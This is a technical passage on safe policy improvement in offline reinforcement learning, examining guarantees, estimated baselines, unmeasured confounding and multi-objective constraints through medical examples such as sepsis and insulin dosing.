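Ordinary DQN did much worse than the baseline on average, and the worst 10% of its runs got the lowest possible score. SPIBB-DQN improved on the baseline's mean with any threshold of 1 or more. With a threshold of 8 or more, its worst 10% of runs also beat the baseline's. RaMDP, which subtracts a penalty for rare actions, stayed far below the baseline at every setting tested.

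In a preliminary experiment, ordinary DQN trained repeatedly on one dataset produced very different policies, because training starts from random numbers and processes the records in random order. SPIBB's theorem treats only the dataset as random, so it doesn't cover the risk that a hospital using a neural network could get a bad policy from a good dataset through an unlucky training run. SPIBB-DQN's results on this dataset were stable with thresholds of 4 or more.

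SPIBB's theorem does not cover SPIBB-DQN, for several reasons:

- The theorem requires a finite number of states, and its slack grows with that number. The helicopter has infinitely many.
- Ten records of the same state are ten samples from the same probabilities, but ten records of similar states are not. A pseudo-count of 10 therefore doesn't limit the error as a count of 10 does.
- The distance depends on the units. A hospital would have to decide how large a difference in blood pressure counts as much as a year of age.
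- Laroche and colleagues prove that their training rule leads to SPIBB's policy in finite problems if the values satisfy it exactly. A neural network satisfies it only approximately.

The helicopter results are good evidence that copying the baseline in unfamiliar states prevents many failures, but they don't give a failure probability for a new problem. The researchers also chose among thresholds by testing the policies in the simulator, which a hospital with only archived data cannot do.

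### Letting a critic choose the least favourable values

A different method comes with a proof designed for large state spaces. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, set up a game between two learners. The *actor* proposes a policy π. The *critic* chooses a function f that estimates the value of each action, and looks for one that makes the policy seem worse than the baseline without contradicting the records. Their method, ATAC, scores the policy by

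L(π, f) = average over the recorded states of [ f(s,π) − f(s,a) ],

where a is the action that the doctors took and f(s,π) is the average value of the actions that π would choose. The critic minimises L(π, f) + βE(π, f). The term E measures how far f is from satisfying the rule that an action's value equals its reward plus the discounted value of what follows. The number β determines how much such errors count. The actor then looks for the policy with the highest L against this critic.

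The proof that the result is no worse than the baseline is short:

1. If f is the policy's true value function, E is zero and L equals 1 − γ times the policy's true gain over the doctors.
2. The critic chooses the function with the lowest total, so its total is no higher than the true function's. Since βE is never negative, L is at most 1 − γ times the true gain.
3. If the actor copies the doctors, L is zero for every f. The best policy therefore has an L of at least zero, and by step 2 its true gain is at least zero too.

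The argument, which also underlies the minimisation of worst-case regret in small problems, works for every β ≥ 0. With β = 0, the critic does not use the rewards and the method only imitates the doctors. A higher β makes the critic fit the rewards more closely and leaves more room for improvement. The method also needs only the doctors' recorded actions, whereas SPIBB needs the probabilities of those actions.

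The proof requires the critic's class of functions to contain the true value function of every policy the actor could propose. The actor must be able to reproduce the doctors' policy, and it must find the best policy in the game. The averages must also be exact, which would take unlimited data.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* explains that, with finite data, a critic often cannot learn the true value functions even if its function class contains them. Cheng and colleagues therefore also assume *completeness*, which means that updating any function in the class by one step of reward and discounting gives a result close to some function in the class. A larger network does not automatically satisfy this, because the class must also contain a close match for the update of each function the network adds. A hospital cannot confirm from its records alone that these conditions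 hold for every policy.

ATAC did better than other leading methods on a range of simulated robot control tasks. In one of them, it beat the behavior policy with values of β from 0.01 to 10, while a method that maximised a pessimistic estimate of performance, without comparing it with the behavior policy's, worked only in a narrow range. This supports the prediction that ATAC is not very sensitive to β. However, the comparison shows the middle half of ten training runs, so it gives little evidence about failures that occur once in 20 or 100 runs. The version for neural networks also replaces the exact steps of the game with approximate training.

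### Recent theory for neural networks

*Beyond State-Wise Mirror Descent* (Li, Zhang and Jiang, 2026) removes some of these restrictions. According to the paper, earlier computationally practical algorithms with comparable guarantees handled only small sets of actions. Those algorithms adjust the policy in each state separately, but a neural network shares its parameters among states, so a change that helps in one state may do harm in another. The paper extends the guarantees to policies with shared parameters, and to large or continuous sets of actions such as drug doses.

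*Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) trains a policy on several models that could each explain the data. It proves that a small enough update improves the return, but only if the program solves each update exactly and the probability it assigns to each model stays fixed. For neural networks, the paper proves a bound on the error that approximate training leaves in the policy, which is weaker than guaranteeing improvement.

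Delgrange and colleagues come closest to the original form of safe policy improvement. They train a neural network to compress the state and a *world model* to predict rewards and transitions between compressed states. Their theorem says that the true gain is at least the gain in the world model minus

ζ = T × (L_R/γ + K × L_P) × [ 1/(1/D − γ) + 1/(1 − γ) ].

T is the average length of an episode, and L_R and L_P are the model's average errors in predicting rewards and transitions on the baseline's data. K measures how strongly values can differ between compressed states, and D is the largest factor by which the new policy raises the probability of any action.

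D must be below 1/γ. With the vasopressin study's discount factor of 0.99, the new policy could raise an action's probability by at most about 1% of its old value, for example from 0.30 to 0.303. The model would also have to be extremely accurate. Suppose episodes last 120 hours, the compressed states are discrete, the model predicts rewards perfectly and D is 1.005. To keep the slack to a tenth of the largest possible return, the predicted transition probabilities could be off by only about one in a million on average.

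DeepSPI, the algorithm based on this theorem, matched or beat two established methods across 57 Atari games, although it only discourages changes outside the permitted range and does not forbid them. A variant improves the policy only on trajectories imagined by the world model, which is closer to what a hospital with a fixed archive would have to do. This variant made progress in several games, but its median score was below those of the established methods, even though, unlike the hospital, it could keep collecting new data.

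## When the human's policy is unknown or uses unrecorded information

A hospital's records show that a doctor started vasopressin at a certain hour, but not how likely the doctor was to do so. Importance sampling divides by that probability, and SPIBB copies it where the records contain too few examples. The hospital can estimate it from how often doctors chose each action, but the estimation error weakens the safety guarantee, which must allow a larger shortfall from the doctors' performance and holds with less confidence. If the doctors relied on information missing from the records, the problem is harder because more data doesn't help.

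### Estimating the doctors' policy

Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes use the simplest possible estimate in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*:

π̂_b(a|s) = n(s,a) / n(s),

where n(s) is the number of times state s appears in the records. They then run SPIBB or Soft-SPIBB with π̂_b in place of the true policy. Satija, Pineau and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Objective SPIBB*, and Galesloot and colleagues assume a known baseline and point to this work for cases where it is unknown.

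The theorem starts from an algorithm that achieves slack ζ with failure probability δ when it knows the baseline. With the estimate, the new policy still has to match the real doctors, but the two numbers become

failure probability = δ + 2δ′

slack = ζ + (2R_max / (1 − γ)) × √( (3|S||A| + 4 ln(1/δ′)) / (2N) ).

N is the number of trajectories, and the user chooses δ′. If δ and δ′ are both 0.05, the failure probability triples to 0.15.

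No setting of the algorithm reduces the added slack. If one did, as Simão and colleagues point out, one could take an empty dataset, pretend that an optimal policy had produced it, and expect to improve on that policy. The added slack also depends on the number of patients, not the number of recorded hours, because the hours of one patient's stay are not independent.

The sepsis problem in the next section has 750 states, 25 actions and 20,954 trajectories. With γ = 0.99 and δ′ = 0.05, the added slack is 200R_max × √(56,262 / 41,908), or about 232R_max. Returns lie between −100R_max and 100R_max, so two policies can differ by at most 200R_max, and the bound is vacuous even if ζ is zero. Reducing the added slack to 200R_max would take about 28,000 trajectories, and reducing it to 20R_max would take about 2.8 million.

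### Two informal steps in the proof

The proof compares the new policy with π̂_b, and then π̂_b with the doctors. The second comparison depends on how often each policy visits each state-action pair. It adds the distance between the doctors' true frequencies and the recorded ones to the distance between the recorded ones and the true frequencies under π̂_b.

A concentration inequality limits the distance between the doctors' true frequencies and the recorded ones. It doesn't directly apply to the distance between the recorded frequencies and those of the estimated policy π̂_b, because π̂_b was fitted to the same records. Simão and colleagues argue that this dependence can only help. They expect π̂_b to be closer to these records than to an independent dataset of the same size, so they use the inequality for this distance too.

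The claim is correct with one state and one decision, because π̂_b reproduces the recorded frequencies exactly and the distance is zero. With several decisions, chance also affects how patients respond, and a positive correlation does not by itself limit how often the distance is large. The general claim is plausible, but the paper does not prove it.

The comparison between the new policy and π̂_b has a similar gap. The proof applies the original guarantee as if π̂_b had produced the records, on the grounds that π̂_b makes them more likely than the true policy does. But that guarantee is for datasets sampled from a policy fixed in advance, and π̂_b is estimated from the dataset, so it changes with each one. A hospital that wants a strict guarantee would need a proof of both steps.

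### What the estimate costs in practice

In random models with 50 states and a strong baseline, Simão and colleagues ran each method 250,000 times per setting. SPIBB's average performance was slightly higher with an estimated baseline than with the true one. With around 100 trajectories or more, its 1% quantile, the score that only 1% of runs fall below, was about the same for both. With fewer, the worst runs were worse with the estimate. These results can't test the theorem, because even with 2,000 trajectories, the largest dataset, the added slack is about 16 for γ = 0.95, while returns lie between 0 and 1.

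They also used the simulated helicopter from the previous section, where a neural network had to learn the baseline from its recorded actions. The table gives the share of 1,000 datasets from which each method produced a policy better than the true baseline.

| Method | 3,000 steps, true baseline | 3,000 steps, estimated | 10,000 steps, true baseline | 10,000 steps, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
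| SPIBB | 93% | 58% | 99% | 97% |
| Soft-SPIBB | 99% | 76% | 100% | 99.6% |

RaMDP, which needs no baseline, succeeded on 0.6% of the 3,000-step datasets and 88% of the 10,000-step ones. The estimated baseline is good enough for SPIBB with 10,000 steps, but with 3,000 steps SPIBB failed to beat the baseline on 42% of datasets. Copying the human is safe only if the copy is accurate, and with 3,000 steps the network's copy scored only 1.47 on average, against 2.27 for the baseline.

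In the held-out test, errors in the estimated probabilities multiply across decisions. If doctors give a treatment with probability 0.02 and the hospital estimates 0.01, every patient who received it counts twice as much as they should. If each factor in the weight is 5% too high, the weight after 120 hourly decisions is about 350 times what it should be.

### The frail patients

Now suppose half of all patients look frail, and doctors notice this at the bedside but don't record it. Doctors give a certain drug only to the robust patients, of whom 90% survive. The frail patients go without the drug, and 60% of them survive. Only 30% would survive if they took it.

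In the records, 90% of patients survive with the drug and 60% without it. A program that uses only the records gives the drug to everyone. Survival stays at 90% among robust patients but falls to 30% among frail patients, so overall survival drops from 75% to 60%.

None of the methods so far prevents this. Both choices have plenty of records, so SPIBB can switch everyone to the drug. In the held-out test, the estimated probability of receiving the drug is 0.5, so each treated patient has a weight of 2, and the estimated survival rate is 90%. With 10,000 patients, Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% lower bound of about 88%, but only 60% of patients would survive under this policy. A larger dataset would move the bound closer to 90%.

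The assumption that fails is *unconfoundedness*: among patients with the same recorded state, the doctor's choice must carry no further information about how they would respond to each treatment. Frailty is an *unmeasured confounder*, which *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) defines as an unrecorded factor that influences both the action and the reward. Bruns-Smith and Zhou (2023), in *Robust Fitted-Q-Evaluation and Iteration under Sequentially Exogenous Unobserved Confounders*, give a formula for the resulting error. If u is the hidden factor, the recorded frequencies approach

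Σ_u P(u|s) × [π_b(a|s,u) / π_b(a|s)] × P(outcome | s,a,u),

whereas the hospital needs the same sum without the ratio in brackets. For the drug, the ratio is 1/0.5 = 2 for robust patients and 0 for frail ones, so the frail disappear from the calculation. The argument for importance sampling relied on the patient's factors being the same under both policies. Here they differ, because the recorded response to the drug depends on whom the doctors chose to treat.

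Even copying the doctors can do harm. Suppose that 80% of robust patients survive without the drug. A program that copies the recorded frequencies gives the drug to a random half of patients, and only 65% survive, compared with 75% under the doctors. Returning No Solution Found is still safe because the doctors keep deciding. A hospital that uses SPIBB could also let the doctor decide in states where the method would copy every probability.

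*Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) uses hormone replacement therapy as a case study. In a large observational study, women who took hormones had 40–50% less coronary heart disease. In the parallel randomised trial, researchers had to stop the hormone treatment early because it raised the rate of heart disease to a dangerous level. One proposed explanation for the difference is that women who chose hormones also tended to exercise more and eat better.

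### Records from several doctors or many years

Sometimes the missing information, such as the doctor's identity or the date, is on file, and the hospital can add it to the state.

Pooling records from several doctors can make the estimated policy π̂_b wrong if the state omits earlier treatments. Suppose two doctors treat equal numbers of patients, and one always gives treatment A twice while the other always gives B twice. Both courses work, but a mixed course fails. If the state omits the first treatment, π̂_b picks A or B with equal probability each time, so half the patients get a mixed course. Including the first treatment in the state fixes this, even with pooled records.

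Pooling also causes confounding if the doctors who favour a drug have healthier patients or provide better care in other ways. Adding the doctor's identity to the state removes this source of error but splits the data by doctor. With ten equally busy doctors, it takes about ten times as many records to reach the same count threshold for each action.

Changes over time can have the same effect. Suppose a drug does nothing, but survival rises from 55% to 65% between the first and second half of the records because nursing improves. The share of patients who get the drug also rises, from 10% to 50%. In the pooled records, about 63% of patients survive with the drug and 59% without it, so the drug appears to improve survival. Comparing patients only within each half removes the difference.

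The baseline changes too. A policy with 62% survival would count as an improvement over the 60% average for the whole period, even though 65% of patients now survive under the doctors. The hospital should compare the new policy with recent practice, which leaves fewer records to use. The theorem for estimated baselines assumes that one fixed policy produced all the trajectories, and Simão and colleagues leave data from a sequence of policies to future work.

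### Limiting what the hidden information can do

When nobody recorded the missing information, Kallus and Zhou assume a limit on how strongly it influenced the doctors. Let e(x) be the share of patients with recorded features x who received a treatment, and e(x,u) the share among those who also have the hidden feature u. The user chooses a number Γ ≥ 1 and assumes that

1/Γ ≤ [ e(x,u) / (1 − e(x,u)) ] / [ e(x) / (1 − e(x)) ] ≤ Γ.

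The hidden feature can then multiply or divide the odds of treatment by at most Γ. With Γ = 1, there is no confounding. (Their own formula puts the patient's potential outcome in place of u.) The correct importance weight for each patient, 1/e(x,u), must therefore lie between

1 + (1/Γ) × (1/e(x) − 1) and 1 + Γ × (1/e(x) − 1).

The method looks for the policy with the largest worst-case gain over a baseline across the weights in this range. It applies the same weights to both policies, as in minimising worst-case regret.

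The frailty example falls outside this model because the doctors never give the drug to frail patients. The records therefore contain no evidence of how it affects them, and no finite Γ is large enough. Suppose instead that doctors give the drug to 80% of robust patients and 20% of frail ones, with the same survival rates as before. Half of all patients get the drug, so the overall odds of getting it are 1, while the odds are 4 for robust patients and 1/4 for frail ones. The correct Γ is therefore 4. In the records, 78% of patients survive with the drug and 64% without it. But 60% of all patients would survive if everyone got the drug and 70% if nobody did, compared with 71% under the doctors' policy.

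With Γ = 4, the weights lie between 1.25 and 5. In the worst case for the drug, every treated survivor has a weight of 1.25 and every treated patient who died has a weight of 5. Survival with the drug is then (0.78 × 1.25) / (0.78 × 1.25 + 0.22 × 5), or 47%. In the best case for no treatment, survival is 88%, so the method keeps the baseline of treating nobody. But if the user chooses a Γ of 1.4 or less, the method recommends the drug for everyone, and survival falls to 60%.

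Kallus and Zhou prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy is no worse than the baseline, apart from an error that shrinks as 1/√n. The guarantee holds only if the true weights lie within the assumed range, which cannot be tested with the recorded data. The baseline is also a fixed rule based on recorded features, such as treating nobody, rather than the doctors' own decisions. In the example, the method with the correct Γ achieves 70% survival, which meets its guarantee but is below the doctors' 71%.

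A hospital can compare a new policy with the doctors by requiring its worst case to exceed the average of the doctors' recorded outcomes, which hidden information doesn't bias. For a single decision about survival, no amount of data can certify such an improvement without an assumption that limits the hidden information. Without that assumption, every patient who did not receive the proposed treatment might have died under it. The only guaranteed survivors are then the patients who received it and lived, and they can't outnumber all the patients who survived under the doctors.

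### Choosing Γ, and the evidence

A common way to choose Γ is to leave out one recorded variable at a time and see how much the estimated odds of treatment change. In the hormone data, most variables changed the odds by a factor between 0.8 and 1.2, though age changed them more. Kallus and Zhou found that a policy trained with Γ = 1.14 safely controlled the worst case for true values of Γ up to 1.2. This comparison is only a guide, because a doctor's bedside impression may affect treatment more than any recorded variable.

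A randomised experiment is a firmer basis for choosing the limit on unobserved confounding. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used a study of job training in which eligibility was assigned at random. It chose the smallest limit at which the worst-case estimate no longer exceeded the lower bound from the experiment.

To test their method, Kallus and Zhou trained policies on 48,458 women from the observational hormone study and evaluated them on 13,594 from the trial. The outcome was blood pressure, adjusted by an invented bonus for treatment. With a moderate bonus, policies that ignored confounding did worse than treating nobody, while the robust method found an improvement for some values of Γ. With a large bonus, the robust method treated too few women and did worse than the policies that ignored confounding.

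Jin and colleagues criticise the original bound as too loose, which makes the policies overly cautious. Hess, Frauen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, estimate the tightest bound that the assumption allows. In the example, this bound can be written as

worst case = α × (average outcome) + (1 − α) × (average of the worst 1/(1+Γ) of outcomes),

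where α = e(x) + (1 − e(x))/Γ. With Γ = 4, α is 0.625 and the worst fifth of treated patients all died, so the result is 0.625 × 0.78, or 49% instead of 47%. The less often doctors chose a treatment, the more weight its worst outcomes get. Unlike RaMDP's penalty, this adjustment does not shrink as the records grow.

Hess and colleagues tested the methods on simulated data with known confounding. With a true Γ of 2, ignoring the confounding worked best, improving on a random policy by 1.31, compared with 1.21 for Kallus and Zhou's method and 1.12 for Hess and colleagues' own. With a true Γ of 6, Hess and colleagues' method worked best, with an improvement of 0.89, compared with 0.40 for Kallus and Zhou's method and 0.09 for ignoring the confounding. Both robust methods used the correct Γ, which a hospital would not know.

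They also offer a test for improvement over a baseline, which compares the new policy's worst case with the baseline's best case. This comparison is needlessly strict, as in the two-stage example earlier. They describe a favourable estimate as a guarantee of improvement, but their theorem also requires the estimate to exceed a margin for sampling error.

### When decisions follow one another

A policy's value is much harder to bound when confounding can occur at every step. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* reports that applications to sepsis and to a trial for autistic children gave useful conclusions with Γ above 5 if hidden information affected only one chosen decision, but the bounds were uninformative near Γ = 1.5 if it could affect every decision. For rarely chosen actions, each factor in the importance weight can be wrong by nearly Γ, so over ten steps with Γ = 1.5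 the weight can be wrong by a factor of nearly 1.5¹⁰, or about 58.

Bruns-Smith and Zhou work backwards from the last decision, which avoids multiplying weights. At each step, they apply the worst-case formula above, replacing the outcome with the reward plus the worst-case value of the next state. This method works with neural networks and other standard prediction methods. With more than two actions, the bound remains valid but may be looser than necessary.

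The method assumes that the hidden factor is *memoryless*, meaning that its value at one step does not help predict its value at the next once the recorded state is known. A brief flare of symptoms might meet this assumption, but frailty does not, because a patient who is frail at noon is still frail an hour later.

*Sharp Causal Bounds for Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (Alvarez and Ferrando, 2026) makes a similar assumption but sets no limit on the strength of the hidden factor, so the user doesn't have to choose Γ. It names chronic frailty as a case its model excludes. In the last example, its approach would put survival if everyone received the drug between 39% and 89%, because the half of patients who did not receive it might all have died or all have lived had they received it. It also treats the probabilities in the records as exactly known, so its bounds have no failure probability δ.

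### Using the doctor's choice as information

Another approach keeps the doctor involved. In *Blessing from Human-AI Interaction* (Wang, Shi and Qi, 2022), the doctor first recommends an action, and the program uses this recommendation along with the recorded state. If doctors withhold the drug from frail patients, their recommendations reveal who is frail.

The best policy that can use both the doctors' recommendation and the records is never worse than the doctors, because always following the recommendation is one such policy. It is also never worse than the best policy based on the records alone. In one example, the human acts only on a hidden feature and earns 0.6, while the best policy based on the recorded feature earns 0.4. A policy that combines the recommendation with the recorded feature earns 1.0.

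Learning such a policy from old records is difficult because they don't show how patients would have fared if the doctor's choice had been overruled. Wang and colleagues handle this by using recorded variables that carry indirect information about the hidden factor, but this requires further assumptions about how the variables relate to that factor. To use the policy, the hospital also has to keep asking doctors for a recommendation, and the doctors have to choose as they did before. If they start recommending the drug more freely because they expect the program to correct them, their recommendations no longer identify frail patients.

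## Adding harm as a quantity that must not get worse

A guarantee on return limits harm only if the reward counts every harm at its proper weight. A hospital that doubts its weights can measure harm separately and require a guarantee on that measure too. Researchers have extended both main mechanisms, testing a candidate policy on held-out records and copying the doctors where there are few records, to provide this second guarantee.

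### Letting the user name the harm

An ordinary learning algorithm looks for the solution with the highest score. To prevent a particular harm, the user has to put it into the score, which means deciding how much it should count, or exclude harmful solutions in advance, which means knowing which ones they are. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, shifted this burden to the designer of the algorithm. (*Science* published a later version in 2019.) The user supplies one or more harm measures g₁, g₂ and so on, where a positive value means unacceptable harm, and a failure probability for each. The designer then looks for an algorithm that scores as well as possible while satisfying

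P( gᵢ(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δᵢ for every i.

Here D is the dataset and a(D) is the solution that algorithm a computes from it. Thomas and colleagues call such algorithms *Seldonian*, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*.

For treatment policies, let h(τ) be the harm in one trajectory, for example 1 if the patient had a severe bleed and 0 otherwise. The harm measure is then

g(π) = average of h under π − average of h under π_b,

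which is positive if the new policy causes more bleeds than the doctors. The user only has to recognise a severe bleed in a record, and doesn't need to know how often any policy causes one. The held-out test can check this condition if −h takes the place of the return.

Safe policy improvement is the special case with g(π) = ρ(π_b) − ζ − ρ(π), which is zero or less exactly when the new policy falls short of the doctors' policy by at most ζ. Other harm measures need no baseline. In one experiment, Thomas and colleagues predicted the grades of 43,303 university students from their entrance exams. Standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. The Seldonian versions kept the average errors for the two groups within 0.05 grade points of each other, with a probability of about 95%.

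The framework covers only the harms that the user names, a limit that a later section takes up.

### Insulin doses for a simulated patient

Thomas and colleagues also tested the framework on type 1 diabetes, where a policy decides how much insulin a person injects before a meal. Too much insulin causes hypoglycemia, or dangerously low blood sugar. The researchers used a detailed simulator of human metabolism, treated each day as one trajectory, and measured harm by the prevalence of hypoglycemia. They compared a Seldonian algorithm with a similar ordinary one over 200 trials. Both started from records produced by an initial dosing policy.

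The ordinary algorithm always changed the policy and often made hypoglycemia more common, even though its reward function penalised hypoglycemia. According to a medical study the paper cites, such an increase could triple the death rate over five years. The Seldonian algorithm did not increase the prevalence of hypoglycemia in any trial and could improve on the initial policy with three to six months of data.

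No failures in 200 trials is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 1.5%, at 95% confidence. With little data, the algorithm often kept the initial policy, which cannot count as a failure. The experiment also used a known initial policy and a simulator that never changed, so it supports the method under favourable conditions.

### Why a weighted sum is not enough

The insulin experiment shows that a penalty in the reward may not prevent harm. Estimation errors are one reason, but a penalty can fail even when every number is known exactly. Suppose doctors choose among three treatments for one group of patients:

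| Treatment | Doctors' probability | Survivors per 100 | Severe bleeds per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 70 | 4 |
| B | 0.2 | 80 | 9 |
| C | 0.2 | 60 | 1 |

Under the doctors' policy, 70 of 100 patients survive and 4.4 have a severe bleed. If the reward is survivors minus bleeds, their policy scores 65.6 and giving everyone B scores 71. A guarantee on this reward would allow giving everyone B, although bleeds would more than double.

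Raising the weight on bleeds creates the opposite problem. If each bleed counts three times, the doctors score 56.8 and giving everyone C scores 57, so the guarantee would allow a policy under which ten more patients in every hundred die. With a weight of 2.5, both policies fail, but giving B to 20% of patients and A to the rest still passes, even though it raises bleeds from 4.4 to 5.

Satija and colleagues therefore require the new policy to do at least as well as the baseline on each signal separately, within the slack. In the example, the policy with the most survivors under this rule gives A to 92% of patients and B to 8%. Survivors rise to 70.8 and bleeds stay at 4.4. The user's weights are used only to choose among policies that meet both conditions. With a weight of 3 on bleeds, the best choice is A for everyone, which leaves survival at 70 and lowers bleeds to 4.

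### Solving one small problem in each state

Multi-objective SPIBB, the method that Satija and colleagues proposed, extends this rule to sequences of decisions. It builds on Soft-SPIBB, which gives each state a budget for changes and charges more for actions with few records. Harms enter as negative rewards. In each state, the method looks for the action probabilities that

maximise Σ_a π(a|s) × Σ_k λ_k q_k(s,a)

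subject to

Σ_a e(s,a) × |π(a|s) − π_b(a|s)| ≤ ε

and, for every signal k,

Σ_a π(a|s) × q_k^b(s,a) ≥ Σ_a π_b(a|s) × q_k^b(s,a).

The user chooses the weights λ_k. q_k(s,a) is the expected total of signal k in the estimated model when action a is followed by the current policy, and q_k^b is the same total when the doctors make the later decisions. As in Soft-SPIBB, e(s,a) measures the uncertainty about an action and ε is the budget. The problem is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. It always has a solution because the doctors' action probabilities satisfy every condition.

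Soft-SPIBB itself has no conditions of the last kind because it has only one signal, and maximising that signal already prevents the policy from getting worse in the estimated model. With several signals, the weighted total can rise while one signal gets worse, so the method has to check each one.

These conditions are stricter than the goal requires because they apply in every state. Suppose a policy would cause one more bleed among low-risk patients and prevent five among high-risk patients. It would reduce bleeding overall, but the method would reject the change for the low-risk patients.

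### Sharing the failure probability among signals

A hospital that tracks several signals wants to limit the probability that any of them gets worse. Satija and colleagues also adapted the held-out test, dividing δ equally among the signals. With two signals and δ = 0.1, the policy has to pass a test on each signal with a failure probability of 0.05. The probability of at least one error is then at most the sum, 0.1.

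This division is unnecessary for a single candidate. If the candidate is worse than the doctors on bleeding, the method makes an error only if the candidate passes the bleeding test, which has probability at most δ. The probability that it passes every test is no higher. A hospital could therefore test every signal at the full δ and accept the candidate only if it passes them all.

The number of candidates is a bigger problem. The adapted test tries ten mixtures of the learned policy and the doctors' policy on the same test records and returns the best one that passes. This brings back the multiple-comparisons problem. Dividing δ among signals does not solve it, but dividing δ by ten, the number of candidates, would.

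In multi-objective SPIBB, adding a signal widens the error bound only slightly, because all signals depend on the same transition probabilities and the number of signals enters the bound only through a logarithm. In the sepsis problem described below, with δ = 0.05, a second signal makes the bound on each action value about 2.5% wider.

Each extra signal makes improvements harder to find because it adds a condition the policy must meet. If a good candidate passes each test with probability 0.8 and the tests are independent, it passes two with probability 0.64 and 17 with probability 0.02. In Satija and colleagues' experiments with up to 17 signals, both methods still found improvements. With more signals, the methods became so conservative that keeping the baseline was usually the best option.

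### Failure rates on a grid with pits

Satija and colleagues first tested the methods on random grids of 100 squares. The program starts in one corner, earns 1,000 points for reaching the opposite corner, and loses 1 point for each step that doesn't reach it. About 30% of the squares are pits, and a separate signal subtracts 1 point for each action taken in a pit. The baselines mixed the best policy with one that chooses every move at random, in various proportions. A run counted as a failure if the new policy was worse than the baseline on either signal.

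The researchers used 100 grids, 12 combinations of weights and baselines, and datasets of 10 to 2,000 trajectories. With δ = 0.1, the results were:

- A learner that maximised the weighted sum in the estimated model failed often at every dataset size, because more data doesn't correct a bad trade-off between signals.
- A learner that also required every signal to be no worse in the estimated model failed often with little data and less often with more.
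- Multi-objective SPIBB and the adapted held-out test failed in fewer than 10% of runs at every dataset size.

The separate conditions therefore prevent bad trade-offs, and the budget or the held-out test protects against errors in the estimates. With a well-chosen budget, multi-objective SPIBB improved the policy more than the held-out test method did with the same data. The researchers chose that budget by checking policies in the true environment of one grid, which a hospital cannot do.

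The theorem doesn't explain these low failure rates. It permits a loss of εv_max/(1 − γ) on each signal, where v_max is the largest possible size of that signal's total. With the study's γ of 0.99, this is 100ε × v_max. Two policies can't differ by more than 2v_max, so the bound guarantees nothing once ε reaches 0.02. Two of the three fixed budgets in the experiment, 0.1 and 1, were above that threshold.

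### Sepsis treatment in intensive care

Satija and colleagues then used the records of 20,954 intensive care patients with sepsis. They grouped the patients' conditions into 750 states and divided time into four-hour steps. At each step, the policy chose one of five dose levels for intravenous fluids and one of five for vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The return was 100 if the patient survived and −100 if they died, discounted by a factor of 0.99 per step.

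The second signal was how rare the treatment was. The policy lost 10 points whenever it chose a treatment that appeared fewer than ten times for that state in the training records. The table gives estimates averaged over ten random splits of the data. A lower rare-treatment cost is better.

| Weights (survival, rarity) | Policy | Survival return | Rare-treatment cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | Clinicians | 64.78 | 13.58 |
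| 1, 0 | Ordinary learner | 97.68 | 27.64 |
| 1, 0 | Multi-objective SPIBB | 66.11 | 13.42 |
| 1, 0 | Held-out test | 65.95 | 13.37 |
| 1, 1 | Ordinary learner | 87.17 | 2.41 |
| 1, 1 | Multi-objective SPIBB | 86.77 | 2.53 |
| 1, 1 | Held-out test | 86.37 | 2.58 |

When only survival had weight, the ordinary learner used rare treatments twice as often as the clinicians did, while the constrained methods used them slightly less often than the clinicians. The held-out test probably left the clinicians' policy unchanged, because its score of 65.95 matches the clinicians' score on a test set that the paper mentions elsewhere, and the score stayed the same when δ rose from 0.1 to 0.7.

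In 722 of the 750 states, clinicians most often gave no vasopressors. The ordinary learner that maximised survival recommended them in 562 of these states, including 295 in large doses. Multi-objective SPIBB with equal weights recommended them in 93, including 47 in large doses. On average, the treatments recommended by the ordinary learner appeared in the records only 5.3 times per state, compared with 61 times for those recommended by multi-objective SPIBB.

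Most of this difference probably comes from the rarity penalty, not the safety conditions. With equal weights, the ordinary learner also beat the clinicians on both signals and scored close to multi-objective SPIBB. The table's scores for multi-objective SPIBB are the same as with an unlimited budget, so the budget had no effect. Satija and colleagues note that equal weights happened to suit this problem and that suitable weights are usually hard to find.

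Rarity is also a poor measure of harm. A rare treatment may be right for an unusual patient, and a common one may be harmful. The rarity signal measures how well the records support a decision, so it addresses the same problem as SPIBB's count threshold. A hospital that wanted to protect patients from bleeding would have to record bleeding itself. Still, a penalty worked better than removing rare treatments. When the researchers deleted every treatment with fewer than 100 records, the ordinary learner's estimated return fell to 11.26, while the version with a penalty reached 86.75.

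All these returns are off-policy estimates, since nobody treated a patient under the new policies. They combine a model of the patients with importance weights. A simple check casts doubt on them. Survivors stayed in intensive care for 57 hours on average, or about 14 steps. With discounting, survival after 14 steps is worth about 87 points. An average return of 86.77 would therefore mean that almost every patient survives, compared with 86% in the records. A return of 97.68 is possible only if almost everyone survives and most stays last two or three steps. Satija and colleagues warn that the policies are not ready for use, and that unrecorded factors may have influenced the clinicians' decisions.

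### Slack expressed as deaths

Slack in the sepsis return can be converted into deaths. If one more patient in a hundred dies, that patient's return falls from 100 to −100, and the average over the hundred falls by 2. Ignoring discounting, a slack of 2 units permits one additional death per 100 patients. With discounting over 14 steps, each additional death lowers the average by about 1.7 units, so the same slack permits slightly more than one.

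For survival, v_max is 100, and the permitted loss εv_max/(1 − γ) is 10,000ε. When Satija and colleagues gave weight only to survival, they set the budget ε to 0.01, which permits a loss of 100 units, or 50 deaths per 100 patients. For the policy with 93 vasopressor recommendations, ε was at least 10, which makes the bound vacuous. In both cases they set δ to 1, so the theorem did not guarantee the bound with any positive probability.

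To permit at most one additional death per 100, the hospital would need a budget of 0.0002. With two signals and δ = 0.05, the uncertainty about an action with n records is about 5.33/√n. If two treatments have 100 records each in some state, the method could move only about one patient in 5,300 from one to the other within this budget. Moving 10% of patients would require 28 million records of each treatment in that state.

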